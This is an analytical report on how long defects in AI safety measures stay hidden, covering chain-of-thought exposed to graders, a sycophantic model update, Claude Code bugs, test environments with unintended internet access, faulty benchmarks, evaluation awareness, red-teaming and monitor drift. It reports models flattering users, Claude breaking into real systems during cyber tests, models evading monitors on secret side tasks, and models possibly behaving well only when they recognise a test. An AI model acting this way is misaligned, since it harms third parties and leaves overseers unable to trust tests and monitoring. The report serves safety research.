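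Redwood Research thinks the larger error would have been easy to find. Someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught it by reading 100 random samples of what the graders received. An automatic test could also change only the reasoning in an attempt and check whether the score changed. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would take a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch most such errors before training would take a couple of person-weeks. These figures are an outsider's guess, and Redwood Research describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

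OpenAI had made a similar mistake, which went unnoticed until it built a system to detect automatically whether graders could see a model's reasoning. It ran the system over past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's own account, reports that this happened in 1.5 per cent of attempts for one of those models, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

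### How much harm the exposure did

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The model did equally well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so in that domain it was not hiding information in the wording. But in tests that asked it to carry out a secret side task while writing long reasoning, it avoided detection about 3.8 per cent of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the exposure had some effect on this ability, but a more capable model might have improved anyway.

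Redwood Research says the exposure significantly reduces its confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. But its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, doubts that the accidents caused most of the problem. He guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of ordinary training. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so training that shapes its answers may also shape its reasoning. If he is right, preventing all such accidents would leave most of the problem unsolved.

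OpenAI concluded that its own accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects, for two main reasons. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to its graders' scores, and a measure of how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

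The Redwood Research reviewer mostly agreed and said that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the news had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model admitted to a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, such cases would make up 15 in a million of all attempts. (The review's figure is ten times too high because of a multiplication error.) The model could then learn to stop admitting the goal while the average scores and OpenAI's measure stayed the same.

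Whether so little pressure can change a model depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer thinks that even a tiny fraction of that amount may exceed the training in almost all published research on the subject. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately exposed reasoning to graders. All but one exposed more samples than the training of any released model had, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties but noted that rare admissions might change at a different speed. The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3 per cent that the training suppressed talk of power-seeking or similar goals.

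Even in that case, a model that tried to do something harmful would probably still reveal it in its reasoning, because it would have to work out the steps. Evidence about what the model wants would be lost. In a safety case, this weakens the argument that the model is trustworthy more than the argument that monitoring can control it.

Correcting the grading code also doesn't repair a model that has already learned from it. Both companies train some new models partly on text from older ones, so a later model could inherit the habit even if its own reasoning never reached a grader. The effects may therefore continue well after engineers fixed the code.

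### Faults that users noticed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later, after widespread reports of excessive flattery, described in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

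Three days is the shortest duration in the table, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The same defect in a little-used model would have done less harm even over a year, though it would probably have lasted longer because fewer people would have complained.

The case also shows that failure rates are hard to estimate from a single product's history. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account of the case, notes that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. If the April update was one of the five, and the only one with a serious defect, the chance of such a defect per update could be anywhere from 0.5 to 72 per cent.

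A year later, Claude Code had problems similar to the serving bugs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The first, on 4 March 2026, lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Anthropic had told users about this change, so it was a poor decision rather than a hidden defect. Anthropic reversed it in April.

The second change, on 26 March, should have cleared old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude lost access to its reasons for earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and trial use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic fixed the bug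 on 10 April. It has promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that the public gets.

Engineers later gave the faulty code to two Claude models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is too few to establish a detection probability, but the result suggests that repeating an inspection with a better inspector may find defects that earlier inspections missed.

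The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic released it on 16 April after it had passed several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider range of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. It removed the instruction on 20 April. This is the table's only clear case of an evaluation revealing a fault in a live product, and Anthropic ran that evaluation because users had complained. Repeating the original evaluations would presumably never have revealed the fault.

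Anthropic did not explain all this publicly until 23 April. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), published nine days earlier in the business magazine *Fortune*, had already reported the complaints.

### Faults in the tests themselves

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic decided to check its own cybersecurity evaluations, which give a model a fictional target to break into, usually on a network with no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 past runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems, at three organisations in all.

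The test network was meant to be isolated from the internet as a safety check, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that supplied the test environments left the machines with internet access. Claude had been told in its instructions that they had none. The earliest incidents of misuse date from April and the review began on 23 July, so the defect had lasted at least 12 weeks, and longer if the connection was open before the first misuse.

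The defect had stayed hidden even when the check was needed. In one run Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. In four other runs it broke into a single company, where it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it has managed to contact noticed at the time. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, which ended the danger before anyone had repaired the test machines.

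Reading transcripts is an indirect way to find such a fault, since it works only if a model has already used the open connection. Trying to load a web page from each test machine would probably have revealed the fault on the first day. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped expose the problem sooner.

Errors in benchmarks have lasted longer still. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests that check whether a solution is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set.

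In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of its advanced mathematics benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, the oldest of which date from November 2024. The errors stayed hidden for at most 19 months, since some people may have known of individual ones earlier.

Developers had used both benchmarks to measure many models, but running a test often does not involve checking it for errors. The direction of the errors also matters, because a programming test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable, while the same mistake in a test for dangerous abilities would make the model look safer. OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, so its audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions.

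### What exposed the defects

User complaints led to the discovery of six of the 12 defects. Three more were found by one-off inspections, namely OpenAI's scan, Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations and the audit of SWE-bench Verified. There is no public account of how the other three were found. None of the nine documented discoveries came from a scheduled inspection, though one of the other three may have.

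The six defects that users noticed lasted a median of about nine days, including the repair. A scheduled test would have to run about every 18 days and catch every defect to match that. Quarterly tests therefore add little to user reports for faults that spoil ordinary answers, provided that somebody acts on the reports.

Users could not have noticed the other defects. Nobody who asks Claude a question can tell whether a grader saw its reasoning during training, or whether a test machine has an internet connection. Where the dates of these defects are known, they lasted from about three months to a year and a half. A request filter that lets harmful requests through is the same kind of defect, so the nine-day median can't be used to estimate how long it would stay broken. Scheduled inspections are most useful for the defects that users are least likely to report.

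### The cases missing from the table

None of the 12 cases is a filter that silently let harmful requests through. Such failures may be rare, they may have gone unnoticed, or a company may have found one and not disclosed it. The table would look the same in each case.

The average time that known defects stayed hidden is too low an estimate for all defects, because it leaves out those that nobody has found yet. Suppose defects begin at a steady rate over 18 months and stay hidden for two years on average, with the same chance of discovery on any day. After 18 months, people will have found only 30 per cent of them, and the average hidden time of those will be 5.3 months, less than a quarter of the true figure. If the true average were 20 years, the average for known cases would still be only 5.9 months. The companies' reports in the table go back only to April 2025, so they could hardly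 show long hidden times even if these were common.

One-off inspections of live systems have the opposite bias. A defect that lasts a year is 12 times as likely to be present on the day of the inspection as one that lasts a month. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Publication is also selective. Eight of the 12 cases come from Anthropic and none from Google, Meta or xAI, which probably reflects differences in disclosure more than differences in how often companies make mistakes. Ranking companies by their known defects would therefore penalize those that report them. Redwood Research, though critical, thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for disclosing theirs.

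The count also understates how many defects scheduled inspections catch, because a defect that a test catches before release rarely becomes an incident. Anthropic reports in its risk update that a routine check of its training tasks found and fixed numerous faults before training began, and that a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. None of these defects has a reported start date, so the table can't include them. Anthropic has not measured how effective its training-task check is, but it knows that some faulty tasks got through.

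## What AI evaluations, red teams and monitors can find

To calculate how long a defect stays hidden, an operator needs the inspection's coverage, C, and its detection probability, p. AI developers rarely publish either. Sampling theory gives p for some kinds of defect, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show several gaps in coverage.

### How many cases a test has to sample

If the filter stops blocking altogether, a single harmful request is enough to show it. But many defects affect only some requests, such as those in one language. Suppose that a defect affects a share f of all cases and that a tester examines n cases chosen at random. Each case misses the defect with probability 1 − f, so the test as a whole finds it with probability

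p = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of cases affected | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 95% |

The first and last rows match the two accidents in which Anthropic's graders saw a model's reasoning. Reading 100 random samples would almost certainly have exposed the larger one, but would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of exposing the smaller.

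A quarterly test of 100 harmful requests has a 63 per cent chance of finding a defect that affects 1 per cent of such requests. The defect stays hidden for 99 days on average, compared with 47 days for a defect that every test finds. With 300 requests, the chance of finding it rises to 95 per cent and the average hidden time falls to 51 days.

These figures assume that the operator draws new requests every quarter. If the operator reuses the same 100, a defect that escapes the first test will escape all the later ones too, because none of those requests triggers it. The first test then finds 63 per cent of the defects, and the later tests find none of the other 37 per cent.

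The calculation that limited λ to about 3/T after a clean record also limits f after a test without failures. The highest plausible value is

f ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 requests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the filter lets through no more than 1 per cent. To bring the limit down to 0.01 per cent, the tester would need 30,000.

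The rule requires independent cases, which AI evaluations often lack. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests a model's attitude to human oversight with 30 questions, each in six wordings. If all six wordings of a question always passed or failed together, 180 clean answers would carry only as much information as 30, and the limit would be 10 per cent instead of 1.7. Kaplan therefore treats the question, not the wording, as the statistical unit. Grading errors can also raise the limit, which doubles if the grader misses half of all failures.

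### Measuring a change in a model

Operators often want to know whether an update has made a model worse. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which the rate of bad answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an evaluator would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version. A finding of "no change" based on 200 answers is therefore very weak evidence that the rate has not risen.

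Kaplan borrows two checks from the calibration of laboratory instruments. The first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. This matters because a model's answers can vary between runs. In a comparison of OpenAI models that Kaplan cites, the same version gave different answers 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time when researchers repeated the questions. The second check adds a known amount of the defect to measure what size of change the test can detect.

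Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from none to all. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge that scored their answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it.

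One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers hardly changed until 90 per cent of its training advice was harmful. At 75 per cent, it still looked like a model trained on correct advice, although measurements of its internal state had shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily too.

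An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would have missed this defect at most of the doses, however many questions the test contained. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the defect could still appear in use. The experiment shows that a test's settings limit its coverage, but it can't show how common such defects are, because it covers only two small models and deliberately induced changes.

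### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, the evaluator sees only the good behaviour. This problem arises mainly in tests of a model's behaviour, because a filter that follows fixed rules treats a test request like any other.

How much test recognition harms an inspection depends on how the model recognises tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 8 per cent of cases but recognises four out of five test cases, at random, and behaves well in those. The evaluator then sees misbehaviour in 1.6 per cent of cases, and 100 cases still have an 80 per cent chance of revealing it. Adding cases would solve the problem, as it does whenever the probability of detection is low.

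A model is unlikely to recognise tests at random, however. If every case in a test suite contains an invented company and a conveniently placed secret, the model may recognise all of them, and neither adding similar cases nor repeating the suite monthly will expose the misbehaviour. The defect is then outside the test's coverage, like the routing change that affects public requests but not the operator's. According to OpenAI, the underlying risk is that a model that behaves well because it believes someone is monitoring it will do so only when it believes this.

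Several groups have measured how well models recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, which were chosen to suit that model from a list of 20. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families, the newest model scored highest.

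The scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. All the models rated real conversations as more lifelike when one of Anthropic's Claude models had written the replies, and which model wrote the replies explained 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. The benchmark also prompts models directly to say whether a transcript comes from a test. A model that can answer correctly may not raise the question unprompted while it works.

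Researchers have looked for unprompted recognition in two other ways, one of which is to examine the model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six models. In all of them, a simple statistical classifier could use these signals to separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

The other is to read the model's reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that during one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was facing such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The company had not trained the model on such tests at that stage. The model may have recognised more tests than these figures show, because it can recognise a test without writing that it has.

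### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its behavioural tests. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while other results changed little. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a comparison, apparently from the same document, in which the model under the strongest intervention misbehaved more often than two earlier Claude models without any intervention, but less often than a third.

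The increase may have occurred because the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test, or because the suppressed signals also help it recognise real attempts at misuse. The intervention also seems to have reduced the model's written mentions of being tested by more than its unspoken recognition of tests, so the full effect could be larger.

Other evidence suggests that recognizing a test has little effect on how models behave. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which models that said they were facing a test behaved much as they did otherwise. In Kaplan's own experiment, the change was as large on the questions that looked most like tests as on the rest. At OpenAI, o3's reasoning about tests increased with no significant net change in its misaligned actions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns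 that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

A good result can also be ambiguous. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempts the model to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the end of the earlier training stage and release. Reasoning about how someone might monitor or score the model also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to act honestly or learned to recognise the test without writing about it.

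Some evaluators have responded by withholding their conclusions. Anthropic did not publish full results from a set of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown awareness of being tested in all of them, and the company didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason. This seems right, because an operator who records such a test as a pass would be counting an inspection that may not have checked the model's real behaviour.

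None of these studies gives a value for C. To calculate it, researchers would need to know what share of a model's harmful tendencies appears only outside tests, and tests can't measure that share.

### Missing a dangerous threshold

Evaluations of dangerous abilities can miss a model that has crossed a danger threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the delay before evaluators detect the crossing in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale, y, and let r(y) be the sensitivity of the available tests at each level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

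If the threshold is y* and the model has reached level y, the chance that the evaluators haven't yet noticed the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this is e^(−k(y − y*)). It has the same form as the chance that a filter has not yet broken, except that danger replaces time.

In the examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one point per period. The examples compare strong tests with weak ones that are a quarter as sensitive.

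| Where the tests are sensitive | Strong tests: average delay | Strong tests: chance of missing the crossing | Weak tests: average delay | Weak tests: chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole scale | 0.5 periods | almost none | 1.5 periods | just under 10% |
| Mainly up to level 6 | just under 0.5 | about 10% | 1.27 | about 40% |

The weak tests in the second row appear faster than those in the first only because the average leaves out the crossings they miss. The same bias affects the average hidden time of known AI defects. If the threshold lies above the level where sensitivity drops, the evaluators miss the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time, even with the strong tests.

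A developer needs tests for abilities both just below the threshold and well beyond it. In the model, repeating a test on the same ability gives the same result, so evaluators learn something new only when the AI reaches a level that other tests cover or when they add new tests. Running the old suite monthly instead of quarterly would help only by catching new threshold crossings sooner.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so 40 per cent is not an estimate for real evaluations. They also list ways tests could get worse as danger increases. Competition may leave developers little time to build harder tests, and a model with an incentive to underperform may score low on the tests that matter most. Even quick detection may not help if staff under deadline pressure dismiss the first warning as a false positive.

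### What red-team audits find and overlook

Red-teamers look for weak points and adapt to what they find, so they can discover a rare defect that thousands of random requests would miss. Because their attempts aren't a random sample, the rule of three doesn't apply, and 300 unsuccessful attempts don't show that the filter's failure rate is at most 1 per cent.

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarised a workshop on red-teaming with participants from universities, government and industry. Red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, and its results describe the system at one moment under particular conditions. The participants agreed that red-teaming had no established best practices.

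The people a developer hires and the tests it asks them to run largely determine what a team overlooks. Specialists in one field may miss harms in another. Most exercises examine a model by itself, so they can miss weaknesses that appear only when an application connects the model to a search engine or another service. The filter's routing change is a weakness of this kind, since neither the model nor the filter is faulty.

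CSET suggests giving the red team an unguarded version of the model as well as the guarded one. If the team can't get harmful answers even from the unguarded version, failing to get them from the guarded one is no evidence that the filter works.

CSET gives no measured find rates, but an operator could estimate one by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, with six on both lists. The first team has found six of the second team's 15, or 40 per cent. If it found 40 per cent of all weaknesses, there are 50 in total, and the two teams together have found 29 of them. The true total is probably higher, because hard-to-find weaknesses tend to be missing from both lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

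### When the grader changes

Many companies use an AI model as a judge to score their product's answers. When the average score changes, either the product or the judge may have changed, as with the human reviewers at micro1.

*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside 200 answers that people have already scored. The current judge then scores one of these "anchors", chosen at random, after every five items from the product. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

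The method tracks evidence of a change in the judge as the winnings of imaginary gamblers. For each scoring criterion and direction of change, one gambler starts with one unit and bets that the gap has moved in that direction. If the judge hasn't changed, each gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit, so the chance that a given gambler ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 in 100. Five criteria and two directions make ten gamblers, so raising the alarm when any of them reaches 100 units keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

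Li tried this on existing collections of assistant answers and summaries, using 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. The change came after item 300. For the streams that had an alarm, the table gives the median number of items between the change and the alarm.

| Change in the judge | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, slightly more lenient | 498 | 555 |
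| Same model with stricter instructions | 370 | 205 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 120 | 140 |

The method detected the new model version in all 60 streams of assistant answers and in 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. A delay of 498 items before the alarm would last a little over an hour at a service that scores 10,000 items a day, and about ten days at one that scores 50.

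The anchors have to reveal a change in the judge before the monitor reacts to it. When Li used only 50 anchors and had the judge score one after every 20 items, the system wrongly blamed the product in 48 of 60 streams of assistant answers where the judge had become artificially harsher. Real declines in the product were also harder to find than changes in the judge. The featured version found 41 of 60 declines in assistant answers and 56 of 60 in summaries.

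This is a single-author preprint that uses simulated streams, although two of the changes to the judge were real. If the judge changes on only one topic, the average over the 200 mixed anchors may hardly move. The human scores also go out of date if the company's standards change.

### Monitors that reveal defects at once

A continuous monitor can turn a hidden defect into a revealed failure. For the request filter, it could compare the number of requests blocked each hour with the usual number. If the filter stopped blocking, the count would fall to zero and the operator would know within hours. The monitor would miss a defect that affected too few requests to change the count noticeably.

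Let V be the share of defects that the monitor reveals at once. These cause downtime only during the repair, r, and the rest wait for the next inspection as before. The unavailability is then

U ≈ Vλr + (1 − V)λτ/2.

With V at 90 per cent and the usual quarterly inspections and one-day repairs, U falls from 6 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. The tenth of defects that the monitor doesn't cover contributes 0.63 percentage points of the remaining U, and the other nine-tenths contribute 0.12. To reduce U further, the operator would have to widen the monitor's coverage or inspect more often for the defects it misses.

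*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared continuous monitoring with scheduled maintenance in a flight simulator. An aircraft used a camera to steer along a runway while disturbances, such as a deteriorating camera, began at random. It crashed between 3.5 and 5.6 times per 1,000 runs on average when maintenance followed a fixed schedule, and never when monitors triggered repairs. A disturbance that began soon after maintenance could cause a crash within 45 runs, whereas the monitors raised the alarm after 15 to 22 runs in a separate experiment.

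The comparison favours the monitors somewhat, because the researchers built them for the simulation's two kinds of disturbance. In the terms used here, V was close to 100 per cent. The schedule also kept the average steering error lower when maintenance came twice as often as disturbances.

### Testing the monitor with planted cases

The monitor is also a safety check and can fail silently. If it develops hidden defects at the same rate as the filter, one every two years, and someone tests it once a year, it is down 21 per cent of the time. It therefore reveals about 71 per cent of the filter's defects immediately, instead of 90 per cent, and U rises from 0.75 to about 1.9 per cent.

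That is still much better than 6 per cent, provided the operator keeps inspecting the filter every quarter. If the operator relied on the monitor and inspected both the filter and the monitor only once a year, the figure would return to nearly 6 per cent.

The operator can inspect a monitor by planting a test case, a known example of what the monitor should flag, and checking whether the alarm reaches the person who should act on it. Li's anchors do this for an AI judge. To test the filter's monitor, the operator could briefly stop a test copy of the filter from blocking and see whether the monitor reacts.

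A working monitor may miss some planted cases, so one miss doesn't prove that it has failed. Suppose a monitor that reads individual conversations flags 90 per cent of planted cases when it works and none when it is broken. If the operator plants one case a day and investigates after three misses in a row, they will discover a broken monitor within three days and investigate a working one needlessly about once every three years. U would then be about 0.77 per cent, almost as low as with a monitor that never fails.

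A partial failure takes longer to find than a complete one. Li's anchors needed hundreds of items to detect a slightly more lenient judge, whereas three were enough to detect a monitor that flagged nothing. Planted cases also have to vary and arrive by the same route as real ones, like the filter's test requests.

### The cost of false alarms

If a monitor checks the filter every day and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, the operator gets 3.7 false alarms a year, compared with about one real alarm every two years. Nearly nine in ten alarms would then be false. If the engineers grew used to false alarms and took a month to investigate each one, U would rise from 0.75 to nearly 4 per cent, and most of the monitor's benefit would be lost.

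*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often five common drift detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The data were census records on people's incomes, not the output of language models. Singh drew a random batch of records for each of 30 simulated days and repeated the experiment five times for each batch size.

The Population Stability Index, a measure popular with banks, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100 and on 12 days with 150. With 200 it gave fewer than two, and from 300 upwards almost none. The index sorts values into ten bins and compares each bin's share with its share in older data. With 50 records, each bin holds only about five, so the shares vary a lot by chance. Even without any real change, the index then averages about 0.18, just below the usual alarm level of 0.2, so a detector that tracks 14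 variables will almost always find at least one above that level.

The other methods gave far fewer false alarms. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised a false alarm but also missed nearly all the real changes that Singh introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, did best overall. It gave less than one false alarm in 30 days and detected the largest change on up to 90 per cent of days.

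Some of Singh's results need caution. A test with a 5 per cent error rate should give an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even on a single variable, so the set-up may have made the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test appear to give unusually few alarms. Singh also writes that using a stricter alarm level to account for the number of variables substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same number of false alarms with and without the adjustment.

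Li found a similar problem in monitoring AI judges. People often repeat a standard statistical test, with a 5 per cent error rate, every time a new score arrives. That error rate applies to a single test, and after 14 independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is more than half. In Li's simulations where nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams of assistant answers and 67 per cent of the streams of summaries.

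The gambling method gave false alarms in only 3 per cent of such streams, but it was slower, taking 498 items to detect the new judge version in assistant answers, compared with 130 for the repeated test. Part of the repeated test's speed was luck, since in 16 of 60 streams its alarm came before the judge had changed.
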